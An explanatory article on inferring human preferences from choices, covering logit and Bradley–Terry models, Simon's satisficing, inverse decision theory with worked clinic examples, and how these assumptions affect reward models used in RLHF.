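# Inferring preferences from human choices when people satisfice or have more than two options

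## What it takes to infer preferences from choices

Preference inference means working out what people value from what they choose. Paul Samuelson began the economic theory of it, revealed preference, in 1938, and psychologists and computer scientists have since developed their own methods. Most of these methods assume that people pick the best available option, with some error. Many also treat each decision as a choice between two options. These simplifications can lead to wrong conclusions about someone who takes the first option that is good enough, or who chooses from more than two.

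Researchers and planners often infer preferences to predict what people will choose. Transport planners, for example, want to know how many people will ride a new line before it is built, and commuters' existing choices are evidence of how much they care about time and cost. In the 1970s the American economist Daniel McFadden developed a statistical method for such data, and his work helped predict public transport use, according to the Nobel Prize's profile *Daniel L. McFadden*.

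Designers of AI systems have another reason to infer preferences from choices. A robot that learns from rewards needs a reward function, which gives each possible behaviour a score. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) observe in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that people often find it hard to write the correct function by hand. Researchers therefore try to learn it from what people do. For language models, people compare pairs of outputs, and developers fit a reward function to these comparisons.

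### Records, choice sets and models

Inferring preferences requires a record of choices, such as that one commuter took the bus on Monday and another drove. An analyst can infer little from this record without also knowing the choice set, meaning all the options open to the person in that decision. Somebody who bought an orange may have passed over an apple, a sandwich or the chance to keep the money, and the purchase is evidence of a different preference in each case. By convention, statisticians define the options so that choosing one rules out the others and the list includes every option.

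Sometimes the choice set is known. If a robot's designers show someone two movements and ask which is better, the set has two members. If the person demonstrates a movement instead, Jeon and colleagues take the choice set to be every movement the person could have demonstrated, which nobody has written down. They even treat switching a robot off as a choice, since the person could have left it running. This greatly widens what counts as evidence, but they acknowledge that an analyst who has to guess the choice set may guess wrong, which makes the inferred rewards less accurate.

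Finally, inferring preferences requires a model that links choices to utility, a number for how much a person values an option (usually called reward in machine learning). The simplest model is the maximizer, someone who picks the option with the highest utility in the choice set. Columbia Public Health's *Discrete Choice Model and Analysis* gives this as the working assumption of the whole family of models that explain why people drive, take the subway or walk to work. If a maximizer picks *a*, then u(*a*) ≥ u(*b*) for every other option *b* in the set. One choice among four options therefore yields three comparisons, but they don't show how large the differences in utility are.

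### The logit choice rule

Real people are less consistent than that. The same commuter drives on some days and takes the bus on others, and a strict maximizer with fixed utilities would do so only if the two were exactly equal. The standard remedy is the logit choice rule, in which the chance of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its utility. For an option *a* in a choice set *C* of any size,

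P(*a* from *C*) = exp(β·u(*a*)) / Σ exp(β·u(*b*)), with the sum running over every option *b* in *C*.

Machine-learning researchers usually call it the Boltzmann or softmax rule. In this rule, β measures how closely the person's choices track utility. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that the choice is completely random when β is zero, and that the person becomes a maximizer as β grows without limit. Suppose a commuter's utilities are 2 for driving, 1 for taking the bus and 0 for walking. With β at 1, the rule predicts that the commuter will drive on about 67% of trips, take the bus on 24% and walk on 9%. With β at 3, the share of trips by car rises to 95%.

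For two options the formula reduces to

P(*a* over *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(u(*a*) − u(*b*)))),

so only the difference in utility matters. This is the Bradley–Terry model, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies it as the formal basis of the usual method for training language models on human comparisons. If our commuter can no longer walk, the car takes 73% of trips and the bus 27%. The odds between them are about 2.7 to 1, exactly as before. That constancy is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the assumption that the relative odds of two options do not depend on what else is on offer.

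In ACCESS Magazine, McFadden recalls drawing on earlier work by Thurstone, Marschak and Luce to turn the idea of varying tastes into a practical method. *A simple satisficing model* (Sandorf, Campbell and Chorus, 2022) sets out a derivation of the logit formula that splits utility into a part the analyst can observe and a random remainder. The person still picks the option with the highest total. If the remainders are independent and follow an extreme value distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail to the right), the logit formula follows. In this derivation, the logit chooser is a maximizer whose utilities the analyst sees imperfectly.

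To infer preferences, the analyst uses the model to work backwards from choices to utilities. In the Bayesian version that Jeon and colleagues describe, the analyst starts with a prior belief about which reward functions are plausible, multiplies the probability of each by the logit probability of the observed choice under that function, and rescales the results to add up to one. This often takes too much computation, so many researchers settle for the single set of utilities that makes the record most probable. With either method, the same record may yield different utilities under a different model of choice.

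### Simon's satisficer

In 1955 the American social scientist Herbert Simon proposed a quite different model in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. He saw "a complete lack of evidence" that, in choices of any complexity, people perform the calculations that maximizing requires. In chess, one of his examples, he estimated that sixteen moves from the middle of a game allow about 10²⁴ legal variations, and found that a player who looks only for a clearly winning position could manage by examining fewer than a hundred.

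His other main example is the sale of a house. The seller has an acceptable price in mind, say $15,000, and counts anything above it as satisfactory. Simon anticipated the objection that any sensible seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, even if both are satisfactory. One of his replies is that offers may arrive one at a time, so the seller must accept or refuse $16,000 without knowing whether a better bid will come. Another is that beyond some point extra money may add so little utility that a scale with two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, is a fair approximation.

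Simon proposed that when people examine options in sequence, they take the first one they find satisfactory. In his example of selling a house, the order of the offers determines which one the seller accepts. In chess, he admitted that he could not predict which of several winning moves a player would choose, because no theory predicts the order in which the player will think of them. Anyone inferring preferences from choices faces the same difficulty, because the choice depends partly on the order of search.

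Simon's 1955 article does not name the procedure. He called it "satisficing" in a 1956 follow-up, as the literature review *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) recounts.

Aguiar, Boccardi and Dean (2015), in *Satisficing and Stochastic Choice*, formalize the satisficing model. A satisficer has a utility for each option, an acceptance threshold and a search order. The satisficer examines the options in that order and takes the first one whose utility is at least as high as the threshold. If no option meets the threshold, the satisficer takes the best one in the choice set. Their example is a traveller in an airport bookshop who wants a book that is funny, well reviewed, long enough for the flight and not by Dan Brown. The search order can vary between visits, perhaps because the traveller browses by author one day and by genre another, or because the shop has moved the thrillers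 to the front.

Maximizing is a limiting case of this model, because a satisficer whose threshold is too high for any option to meet examines them all and takes the best. With a low enough threshold, the satisficer takes whatever comes first. Sandorf and colleagues also consider people who, when they find no acceptable option, decline to choose, take the last option they saw or pick at random. Simon let the threshold rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce.

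Under this model, a person can choose an option without preferring it to the others. Caplin and Dean (2011) explain in *Search, choice, and revealed preference* that choosing one option over another conveys a preference if the person knows every option, but after an incomplete search, the person may not have known that a better one was there. In an experiment by Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), reported in *Search and Satisficing*, most subjects searched one option at a time and stopped at one that was good enough.

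### A diner and four meals

For example, a diner eats every day at a canteen that always offers the same four meals, A, B, C and D. Their utilities for the diner are 10, 8, 7 and 3, and the diner's acceptance threshold is 6, so A, B and C are acceptable. The counter with C is nearest the door, so the first acceptable meal the diner reaches is C on 60% of days, A on 20% and B on 20%. On some days the diner reaches D before any of these, but walks past it because its utility is below the threshold.

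| Meal | Utility | Acceptable? | How often it is the first acceptable meal | How often the diner chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | Yes | 20% | 20% |
| B | 8 | Yes | 20% | 20% |
| C | 7 | Yes | 60% | 60% |
| D | 3 | No | – | Never |

An analyst with access only to the canteen's till would see the last column and nothing else.

### Noise, indifference and the cost of looking

The logit rule, which would treat the diner as a maximizer who makes mistakes, cannot produce these frequencies from these utilities. For any β above zero, it gives the better of two options the higher probability, so the diner would have to choose A more often than C and would sometimes choose D. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), which uses the rule, describes it as a model of an inability to optimize. The diner's pattern comes instead from the position of the counters, and more days of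 data would not average it away. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more generally that random error does not account for systematic departures from the optimum, and they list satisficing among those departures.

The term "satisficing" adds to the confusion because it is also used for a very different kind of agent. Jeon and colleagues call an agent satisficing if its average reward is within a set distance of the best possible, and they derive the logit rule as the most random behaviour such an agent can have. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) repeats this usage. Unlike Simon's house seller, this agent has no acceptance threshold and no search order.

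Indifference is harder to tell apart from satisficing. Aguiar and colleagues point out that a person who examines every option, ranks all the acceptable ones equal at the top and breaks the tie at random would make the same choices as their satisficer. Some of the models that Artinger and colleagues review leave out search and treat satisficing as this kind of perceived equality. The till record is the same for both kinds of diner, but they differ in what they would gain from a better option. If a waiter swapped C for A, the satisficing diner would gain 3 units of utility and the indifferent diner would gain nothing.

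An economist may object that the diner is a maximizer after all, once the trouble of looking counts as a cost. There is good mathematics behind the objection. Dean (2017), in *Search and Satisficing*, a set of lecture slides, works through the case of a car buyer who knows how the utilities of the cars on a lot are spread, must pay a cost *k* to inspect each one, and can go back to any car already seen. Another look helps only if the next car beats the best so far, so the expected gain from looking shrinks as the best so far improves. At some utility u\* the gain exactly equals the cost:

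*k* = ∫ (u − u\*) f(u) du, taken over all utilities u above u\*,

where f(u) is the probability density of finding a car of utility u. The buyer does best to keep looking while every car so far is worse than u\*, to stop on finding one that is better, and to go back for the best if none is. This is the satisficer's rule exactly.

If the diner expects utilities to be spread evenly between 0 and 10, the equation becomes *k* = (10 − u\*)²/20. A threshold of 6 is then optimal when examining a meal reduces utility by 0.8 units. If examining a meal reduces utility by only 0.2 units, the threshold rises to 8, and the diner would refuse C. Dean also derives the predictions that the threshold rises when utilities are more widely spread around the same average and that it does not depend on how many options there are. He warns that the result needs rather specific assumptions, such as a buyer who learns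 nothing about the spread of utilities while searching.

Simon knew this argument and had worked out an optimal acceptance price for the house seller in his own appendix, but he thought it required people to know too much. The seller would need almost complete information about the probabilities of future offers, and people in general do not know what further search would cost them. Simon's seller instead starts with a high price and adjusts it after watching the offers. Artinger and colleagues trace two research traditions to this split. One deals with situations where the probabilities are known, and satisficing is usually second best or the solution to an optimal search problem. The other deals with situations where nobody can calculate the optimum, and a simple threshold may do better than an elaborate method. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) moves further from the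 economist's reading by treating a range of acceptable outcomes as the target itself. As long as the canteen stays the same, all these accounts fit the diner's choices equally well. They differ on what happens when looking becomes easier or harder, and on whether the diner would want help finding A.

### Where the assumption of maximizing enters

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish the descriptive claim that people roughly maximize a utility function from the normative claim that rational agents and AI systems ought to maximize one. They challenge both, for reasons that go well beyond satisficing, and observe that most approaches to aligning AI with human values combine several such assumptions.

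The description affects which preferences the analyst infers. An analyst who assumes the diner is a maximizer with a little noise will wrongly infer from the 60% share that C is the favourite, and will wrongly rank A no higher than B.

Scoring behaviour by the reward it earns applies the standard. Suppose the analyst has the utilities right. On most days the diner chooses C, which earns 7 when A would have earned 10, so the score shows a shortfall of 3, even though the diner wanted a meal worth at least 6 and got one. Satisficing regret, which counts only shortfalls below the acceptance threshold, would be zero. The ordinary score isn't necessarily mistaken, because A is worth more to this diner, and an assistant that could find it without trouble would help. Which measure is better depends largely on whether the diner uses the threshold because time is short or because a meal worth 6 is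 enough.

The two assumptions can also compound each other. An assistant that inferred from the till records that C is the diner's favourite, and then tried to maximize the diner's reward, would bring C every day and get a perfect score by its own measure.

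## Deciding whether a decision can be reduced to two actions

Before inferring preferences from a record of choices, an analyst has to decide which actions to count as separate. Counting only two is tempting because the record may not distinguish more, as when a hospital's files list only who received treatment, and because the mathematics of two actions is much simpler than that of three. Inverse decision theory covers this two-action case, using people's decisions under uncertainty to infer how they weigh one kind of mistake against another.

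Inverse decision theory began in medicine. Finding the best procedure for a disease requires a loss (utility with the sign reversed) for each thing that can go wrong, and doctors find it hard to put numbers on these losses. In *Inverse decision theory*, Swartz, Cox and colleagues (2006) instead started with the accepted procedure for diagnosing and treating precancerous lesions of the cervix and looked for the losses that would make it optimal. The result is a region of possible losses rather than a single set.

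### Two states, two actions and one number

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, gave the first statistical analysis of the method. Their running example is an emergency doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. There are two states of the world and two actions, so there are four possible losses:

| | Patient is healthy | Patient is sick |
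|---|---|---|
| Discharge | C₀₀ | C₀₁ |
| Treat | C₁₀ | C₁₁ |

Only one number derived from these four affects the doctor's decisions. The doctor can't change whether the patient is sick, so in each column only the extra loss from the wrong action matters. Multiplying both extra losses by the same positive number changes nothing either, so the analyst can scale them to add up to one. Treating a healthy patient then costs *c* and discharging a sick one costs 1 − *c*, where

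*c* = (C₁₀ − C₀₀) / (C₁₀ − C₀₀ + C₀₁ − C₁₁).

Laidlaw and Russell assume that the correct action is always better than the wrong one, so *c* lies between 0 and 1. The higher a doctor's *c*, the more the doctor worries about needless treatment relative to missing a heart attack.

Suppose that, given everything the doctor has seen, the patient is sick with probability *q*. Treating has an expected loss of *c*(1 − *q*) and discharging has an expected loss of (1 − *c*)*q*. These are equal when *q* = *c*, so an optimal doctor discharges the patient when *q* is below this cut-off and treats when it is above. To learn how the doctor weighs the two mistakes, the analyst only has to find the cut-off.

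The same formula applies outside medicine. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of deciding whether to offer academic support to a student who may drop out. Needless support costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, so the cut-off is 100/1,100, or about 9%. The small language models that Yamin and colleagues tested on such problems often acted against the probability they had just stated, and changed that probability when the prompt included costs. The preferences of such choosers would be hard to infer, because the method requires the probability they acted on.

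### How many decisions the analyst needs

Laidlaw and Russell assume that the analyst can calculate *q* for every patient. The analyst lines the patients up by *q*, finds the discharged ones at the bottom and the treated ones at the top, and picks any estimate of *c* that separates the two groups. The estimate will be within ε of the true *c*, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of decisions *m* satisfies

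*m* ≥ log(2/δ) / (p_c ε).

Here ε is the error the analyst will tolerate, and p_c is roughly the density of patients near the cut-off, meaning the share of patients whose probabilities fall in a narrow band beside *c*, divided by the band's width. For a fixed confidence level, the number of decisions needed is thus of order 1/(p_c ε).

The proof uses the band of width ε just above *c*. Each patient falls into it with probability at least p_c ε, so the chance that all *m* patients miss it is at most (1 − p_c ε)^m, and therefore at most exp(−m p_c ε). With *m* as large as the formula requires, that chance is at most δ/2, and the same holds for the band just below *c*. If neither band is empty, the record contains a treated patient at most ε above *c* and a discharged patient at most ε below it, and the estimate must lie between them.

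If patients' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then p_c is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to estimate *c* to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If patients near the cut-off are a tenth as common, the analyst needs 738 decisions. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

When there is no uncertainty, p_c is zero and the method fails completely. For example, nobody would quarantine a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test for a dangerous disease, however much they fear an epidemic or value freedom of movement. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, people who weigh the two mistakes differently will make different decisions. If every *q* is 0 or 1, all optimal choosers behave identically whatever their *c*, so more decisions of the same kind add no information about *c*. This goes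 against the natural expectation that uncertainty makes preferences harder to infer.

An analyst who can choose the cases doesn't have to wait for informative ones. Robertson, Zhang and Koyejo (2023), in *Cooperative Inverse Decision Theory for Uncertain Preferences*, have a computer show the expert a case in the middle of the range where the cut-off might lie, so that each answer halves the range. With a perfectly consistent expert, four answers locate *c* to within 0.05. For inconsistent experts, the computer shows several similar cases and takes the majority answer. One experiment simulated experts who saw only 15 of the 30 features in a breast cancer dataset. After 15 cases, the average error was 0.063, compared with 0.176 for the older method. They tested no real doctors, so we don't know how well people would answer.

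### Choosers who fall short of the optimum

Real doctors also overlook information, and Laidlaw and Russell extend their analysis to some who do. Suppose a doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, but makes the best possible use of them. If the analyst knows this, they can replace *q* with the probability of a heart attack given only those two measurements. The doctor again switches at *c*, and the number of decisions needed stays the same.

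Inferring the doctor's preferences is harder if the analyst doesn't know which information the doctor uses, because the analyst may have to work that out as well. The number of decisions in Laidlaw and Russell's guarantee then grows with 1/ε², so halving the error ε takes about four times as many decisions. The guarantee also requires a technical condition on how the doctor's possible decision rules differ. The same approach can cover doctors who give some symptoms too much or too little weight.

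In all these cases the doctor does as well as possible within some limitation. Laidlaw and Russell show that if the analyst instead knows only that the doctor's average loss is within a fixed distance of the minimum, doctors with different values of *c* can follow exactly the same rule, and no amount of data will separate them. Jeon and colleagues' "satisficing" agent is this kind of chooser.

Laidlaw and Russell do not analyse Simon's satisficer. They also set aside the logit choice rule because it cannot handle systematic errors, and they acknowledge that people may not minimize expected loss at all.

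### A clinic with a third action

Laidlaw and Russell say in a single sentence that their results also apply to decisions with more than two options, because such decisions can be reduced to choices between pairs if independence of irrelevant alternatives holds. Robertson and colleagues repeat the claim, citing them. The assumption often fails in practice, and the reduction can mislead even when the assumption holds.

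In a hypothetical clinic, discharging a sick patient has a loss of 10, treating a healthy one has a loss of 4, and correct decisions have no loss. If the clinic can only discharge or treat, treating has the lower expected loss when the probability that the patient is sick is above 4/14, or about 0.29.

If the doctor can also order a perfectly accurate test with a fixed loss of 1, the expected loss is 10*q* for discharging, 4(1 − *q*) for treating and 1 for testing. An optimal doctor discharges patients when *q* is below 0.1, treats them when it is above 0.75 and tests them when it is in between. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derived formulas for these two cut-offs.

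An analyst whose method accepts only two actions might merge testing with treating, since the doctor did something in both cases. In the merged record, the doctor acts whenever *q* is above 0.1, so the analyst reads *c* as 0.1 and infers that missing a sick patient is nine times as bad as treating a healthy one, when the true figure is 2.5. A colleague might instead merge testing with discharging, since neither group has received treatment yet, then read *c* as 0.75 and infer that needless treatment is three times as bad as a missed illness. The two analysts reach opposite conclusions about which mistake is worse, even though they used the same doctor's decisions.

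Neither analyst would notice the error, because each merged record fits a single cut-off perfectly. If the patients were evenly spread, each analyst could apply the formula above and claim to be within 0.05 of the true value after 74 decisions. More data would make them more confident without correcting their estimates.

The error matters when someone uses the estimate elsewhere. For example, a second clinic that has no test might copy the first doctor's supposed preferences. If patients' probabilities are spread evenly, the correct cut-off gives an average loss of 1.43 per patient, compared with 1.67 for a cut-off of 0.1 and 2.94 for a cut-off of 0.75.

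Leaving out the tested patients doesn't solve the problem. Everyone who remains has a *q* below 0.1 or above 0.75, and any cut-off between those two numbers fits the doctor's decisions. In Laidlaw and Russell's terms, p_c is zero around 0.29, because the doctor tested all the patients whose treatment would have helped locate the cut-off.

Reducing the decision to pairs of actions works if the analyst keeps the pairs separate. The doctor switches from discharging to testing at 0.1, so missing a sick patient is ten times as bad as running a test. The doctor switches from testing to treating at 0.75, so needless treatment is four times as bad as a test. Dividing ten by four gives the correct ratio of 2.5, and hence the correct *c* of 0.29. Laidlaw and Russell's claim is therefore true of this doctor, but it doesn't justify lumping two of the three actions together. The analyst also has to estimate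 two ratios, where the two-action model has one.

Merging can also produce false evidence of discrimination. Laidlaw and Russell propose estimating *c* separately for different groups, such as patients with and without insurance, to check whether a doctor applies the same standard to both. Suppose the doctor weighs the mistakes identically for both groups, but only insured patients at the clinic can have the test. An analyst who merges testing with treating would find a *c* of 0.1 for the insured and 0.29 for the uninsured, and might wrongly conclude that the doctor cares less about missing illness in the uninsured.

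### When the doctor satisfices

So far the doctor has chosen optimally. A satisficing doctor instead takes the first action with an expected loss of at most 2, or the best action if none qualifies.

With two actions, the satisficing doctor behaves exactly like the optimizer, whichever action the doctor considers first. Discharging is acceptable when *q* is at most 0.2, and treating is acceptable when *q* is at least 0.5. In between, neither is acceptable, so the doctor takes the better one and switches at 0.29. An analyst can't detect the satisficing, but still infers the right *c*.

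This holds for any sufficiently demanding doctor. A step in Laidlaw and Russell's proof shows that the worse of the two actions always has an expected loss above *c*(1 − *c*), or 20/7 (about 2.86) in the clinic's units. A doctor who accepts no loss larger than that will never accept the worse action, but a laxer doctor might. For example, a doctor who accepts losses of up to 5 and considers discharging first would discharge every patient with a *q* of up to 0.5. If the same doctor considered treating first, they would treat every patient, because treating never has an expected loss above 4.

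With three actions, even the demanding doctor behaves differently from the optimizer. Suppose the doctor considers discharging first, then treating, then testing:

| Probability that the patient is sick | Loss from discharging | Loss from treating | Loss from testing | Optimizer's choice | Satisficer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 1 | Discharge | Discharge |
| 0.15 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 1 | Test | Discharge |
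| 0.40 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1 | Test | Test |
| 0.60 | 6.0 | 1.6 | 1 | Test | Treat |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 0.4 | 1 | Treat | Treat |

The cut-offs are now 0.2 and 0.5. An analyst who knows that a test costs 1 and assumes the doctor is optimal will infer that a missed illness costs 1/0.2 = 5 and needless treatment costs 1/0.5 = 2. Both are half the true values. Their ratio is still right, so the analyst would correctly predict what the doctor does if the test became unavailable. But the analyst underestimates how much either mistake matters compared with a test.

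That error would show up if the loss from a test rose from 1 to 1.5. With error losses of 5 and 2, testing would never be worthwhile, so the analyst would expect the doctor to stop. The satisficing doctor would test exactly as before, because a loss of 1.5 is still acceptable.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives does not prevent the analyst's error here, since this doctor satisfies it. At a *q* of 0.15, the doctor picks discharging over testing whether or not treating is also possible. The choices from pairs are consistent with the choices from all three actions, but they only reflect the order in which the doctor considers the actions, which the analyst mistakes for preference.

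The analyst would be even further off if the doctor considered testing first. Testing's loss of 1 is always acceptable, so the doctor would test everybody. An analyst who assumed optimality and saw patients with probabilities from 0.05 to 0.95 would conclude that the loss from each kind of mistake is at least 20 times the loss from a test, when the true figures are 10 and 4 times.

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 and other language models medical cases with three possible actions: diagnose illness, diagnose no illness, or defer the decision. They separately asked each model for the probability of illness, then used a logit choice rule to estimate the relative penalties the model placed on the two errors and on deferring. In some settings the models almost always deferred, which Yamin and colleagues interpret as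 a very heavy penalty on wrong diagnoses. But a model that considered deferring first and found it good enough would make the same decisions.

One of their results is hard to explain with fixed costs. When the prompt included a probability of illness, even one the model itself had given earlier, the models deferred less and the estimated cost of deferring rose. This suggests that the costs estimated from near-constant deferral did not reflect something stable about what the models valued. It doesn't show that the models satisfice, since stating a probability may change how they treat the task in other ways.

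### When a two-action model is adequate

The clearest case is a decision that really has only two actions. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, a study of rural Burkina Faso, shows how this can change. Where no malaria test is available, a child's fever is reason enough to treat, because the disease can kill and the drug is fairly cheap. The decision then has a single, low cut-off for treating. When a rapid test becomes available, that cut-off splits into two.

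A third action can also be available but not worth taking. According to the malaria study, there is no reason to test if the result can't change the decision. In the invented clinic, an optimal doctor would never use a test that cost more than 20/7, so the analyst could safely ignore it.

The test's accuracy matters as well as its price. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* gives a formula that includes the chance that a test misses the disease or raises a false alarm. If the clinic's test were wrong for 10% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, the expected loss from testing would rise from 1 to 1.4 + 0.6*q*. The doctor would then test only when *q* was between about 0.15 and 0.57, and merging would distort *c* less.

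An analyst who is unsure can merge the third action with each of the other two in turn and compare the resulting estimates of *c*. For an optimal doctor in a clinic like this one, the true *c* always lies between the two estimates. If the test cost 2.8, the estimates would be 0.28 and 0.30, close enough that a two-action model would do little harm. Estimates of 0.1 and 0.75 are so far apart that the analyst needs to model all three actions. The check won't reliably detect a satisficer, and it is no use for a doctor who tests everyone.

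Merging is also harmless for some purposes. An analyst who only wants to predict which patients this clinic will send home can merge testing with treating and still predict perfectly, as long as the test's price and availability stay the same. Merging becomes a problem when someone interprets the cut-off as a preference and applies it elsewhere.

Even when a decision really has only two actions, the analyst needs the right probabilities, and the chooser must be optimal, limited in one of the ways Laidlaw and Russell cover, or a satisficer who is demanding enough.

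When these conditions fail, analysts can model the extra actions, as researchers did from the start. In *Using Inverse Decision Theory to Determine a C/B Ratio*, Swartz, Cox and colleagues (2004) assigned separate costs to the three steps of cervical screening, which were a smear, an examination called a colposcopy, and a biopsy. They found that treating women straight after a positive colposcopy would be better than the standard procedure if the net loss from treating a healthy woman was less than 1.4 times the incremental cost of a biopsy. They could not have made this comparison with a model whose only actions were "treat" and "don't treat".

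Jarrett and van der Schaar (2020), in *Inverse Active Sensing*, also infer how much a decision maker cares about accuracy, speed and the cost of each test. Their method requires the analyst to know how informative each test is and how likely complications are to interrupt the diagnosis.

Listing more actions does not remove the assumption that the chooser is optimal. The 2006 study of cervical screening found evidence in favour of the standard procedure, but Davies, Cox and colleagues (2007) concluded in *Inverse decision theory with applications to screening and diagnosis* that the procedure was probably not optimal and that a biopsy for every woman with a positive smear would be better. If they are right, losses inferred by assuming the standard procedure was optimal would not match doctors' or patients' actual losses.

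## Building a scale for many options from two-way comparisons

The analyst who kept the clinic's pairs of actions separate had only two ratios to combine. With dozens of options, an analyst needs a systematic way to combine the pairs, usually the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a single score.

### From win rates to scores

The model is easiest to use with log odds, the logarithm of the odds of picking one option over another. For options *i* and *j*, the log odds are the difference between their scores, s(*i*) − s(*j*). They are zero for an even split and positive when people favour the first option. Suppose people pick A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time. Both log odds are about 1, so if C has a score of 0, B has 1 and A has 2. The model then predicts that people will pick A over C 88% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. So with a hundred options,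 99 well-chosen pairs out of the possible 4,950 are enough to link them all.

Real win rates are rarely this consistent, so the analyst looks for the scores that make the recorded comparisons most probable. With those scores, each option's expected number of wins equals its actual number. So if people compare every pair equally often, the option with the most wins gets the highest score, whichever opponents it beat.

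*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) describes how OpenAI used the method for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. People ranked several responses to the same prompt. The developers split the rankings into pairs and trained a reward model, a neural network that scores any response, to predict which response in each pair people ranked higher. They then tuned the language model to produce responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

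Bradley–Terry is the standard model for training reward models, for good statistical reasons. Zhu and colleagues prove that if people follow the model and the true reward is a weighted sum of *d* known features, the error after *n* comparisons shrinks in proportion to √(*d*/*n*), so four times as many comparisons halve it. But scores that are accurate on average can still lead to bad decisions. In an example with four options, always taking the one with the highest estimated score loses at least 0.1 units of reward on average, however many comparisons there are. A rarely compared option can get a score that is much too high, so Zhu and colleagues recommend lowering the scores of options with little data.

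### Red buses and blue buses

Predicting choices from three or more options requires a further assumption, the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) recount that the economist Gérard Debreu identified the main problem with this assumption in 1960, using an example about two buses of different colours and a train.

Suppose a commuter takes each option half the time when offered any two of a red bus, a blue bus and a train. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score and fits the comparisons perfectly. When all three are available, the logit choice rule predicts that the commuter will take each on a third of trips, which implies that repainting some of an all-red bus fleet blue would raise the buses' share of trips from a half to two-thirds. But someone who doesn't care about colour would still take the train half the time, and each bus a quarter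 of the time.

The analyst could not detect this from these pairwise comparisons. Gul and colleagues describe it as the best known of several documented systematic violations.

Nested logit is the standard repair. The analyst puts similar options into groups called nests, and the model treats the decision as a choice of nest followed by a choice within it. The weight of a nest is

V = (Σ exp(u/λ))^λ, summed over the options in the nest.

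The chance of choosing a nest is its share of the total weight, and within the nest the chance of each option is proportional to exp(u/λ). The parameter λ measures how distinct the members of a nest are. At 1 the model is ordinary logit, and near 0 the members count as almost the same option. If all three utilities are zero, the train has a weight of 1 and the nest of two buses has a weight of 2^λ:

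| λ | Train | Each bus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 29% |
| Near 0 | 50% | 25% |

The odds between the two buses still don't depend on the train, but the odds between the train and the red bus now change when the blue bus arrives. Buses that differ only in colour clearly belong in the same nest, but how to group cars or apartments is much less obvious. Nests also don't capture context effects, such as an inferior option making a similar one look better. Capturing those effects requires a model of how people compare options.

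### When people attend to some comparisons more than others

Pairwise comparisons can also mislead when nobody uses them to predict larger choices. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, analyses what happens when people examine some pairs more carefully than others. Xing's model of a comparison is

ℓ = η + β·Δ.

Here ℓ is the log odds of the observed choice, and Δ is the difference in utility that the person would find after considering everything relevant. The attention multiplier β, which cannot be negative, measures how much of that difference affects the choice. The default term η covers everything else, such as a habit of picking the first response. Bradley–Terry assumes η is zero and β is the same for every pair.

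The equation is motivated by the theory of rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of more information against the effort of acquiring it. The more effort the information takes, the smaller β is. Xing presents the equation as a simplification because the full derivation holds only under narrower conditions.

An even split can now mean either that the options are equally good or that one is much better in a way that is hard to notice, as when the worse answer is fluent but contains a subtle error. Bradley–Terry treats both cases as a small difference in utility. The satisficing diner from the canteen is an extreme case, because the diner's β is zero between two acceptable meals and the choice depends only on the default (which counter is nearer).

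#### The cycle condition

Xing gives an exact test of whether any set of scores can reproduce the observed win rates. Take the log odds of A over B, B over C and C over A. If scores exist, the sum is

(s(A) − s(B)) + (s(B) − s(C)) + (s(C) − s(A)) = 0.

The log odds must also sum to zero around every cycle of options that people compared. Conversely, if they do, the analyst can set one option's score to zero and find each other score by adding up the log odds along a chain of comparisons from that option. Any chain to the same option gives the same score.

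Equal attention passes this test, because the scores are then the true utilities multiplied by β. Some defaults also pass it but distort the scores. For example, if people favour concise answers by a fixed amount, the fit adds that amount to the score of every concise answer. Unequal attention usually fails the test. So does nested logit, unless the options within each nest are equally good, because it multiplies the difference in utility by 1/λ for pairs within a nest and by 1 for pairs from different nests.

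#### Every majority right, and the ranking wrong

Xing's main example has three options, A, B and C, with utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and no defaults. The log odds in favour of the better option are ε for A against B, ε for A against C and 5ε for B against C. With ε at 0.4, the comparisons look like this:

| Pair | Difference in utility | Attention multiplier | Log odds | Share picking the better option |
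|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% |

Most people pick the better option in every pair, but the log odds around the cycle add up to 2 instead of zero. For small ε, Xing shows that the Bradley–Terry scores are about 8ε/3 for A and 10ε/3 for B, with C at zero. At ε = 0.4, they are roughly 0.98 and 1.11, so B ranks above A in both cases.

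In 100 comparisons of each pair, A beats B 60 times and C 60 times, for 120 wins. B beats A only 40 times but beats C 88 times, for 128 wins. B scores higher than A, even though people usually choose A over B, because people easily see that B is better than C.

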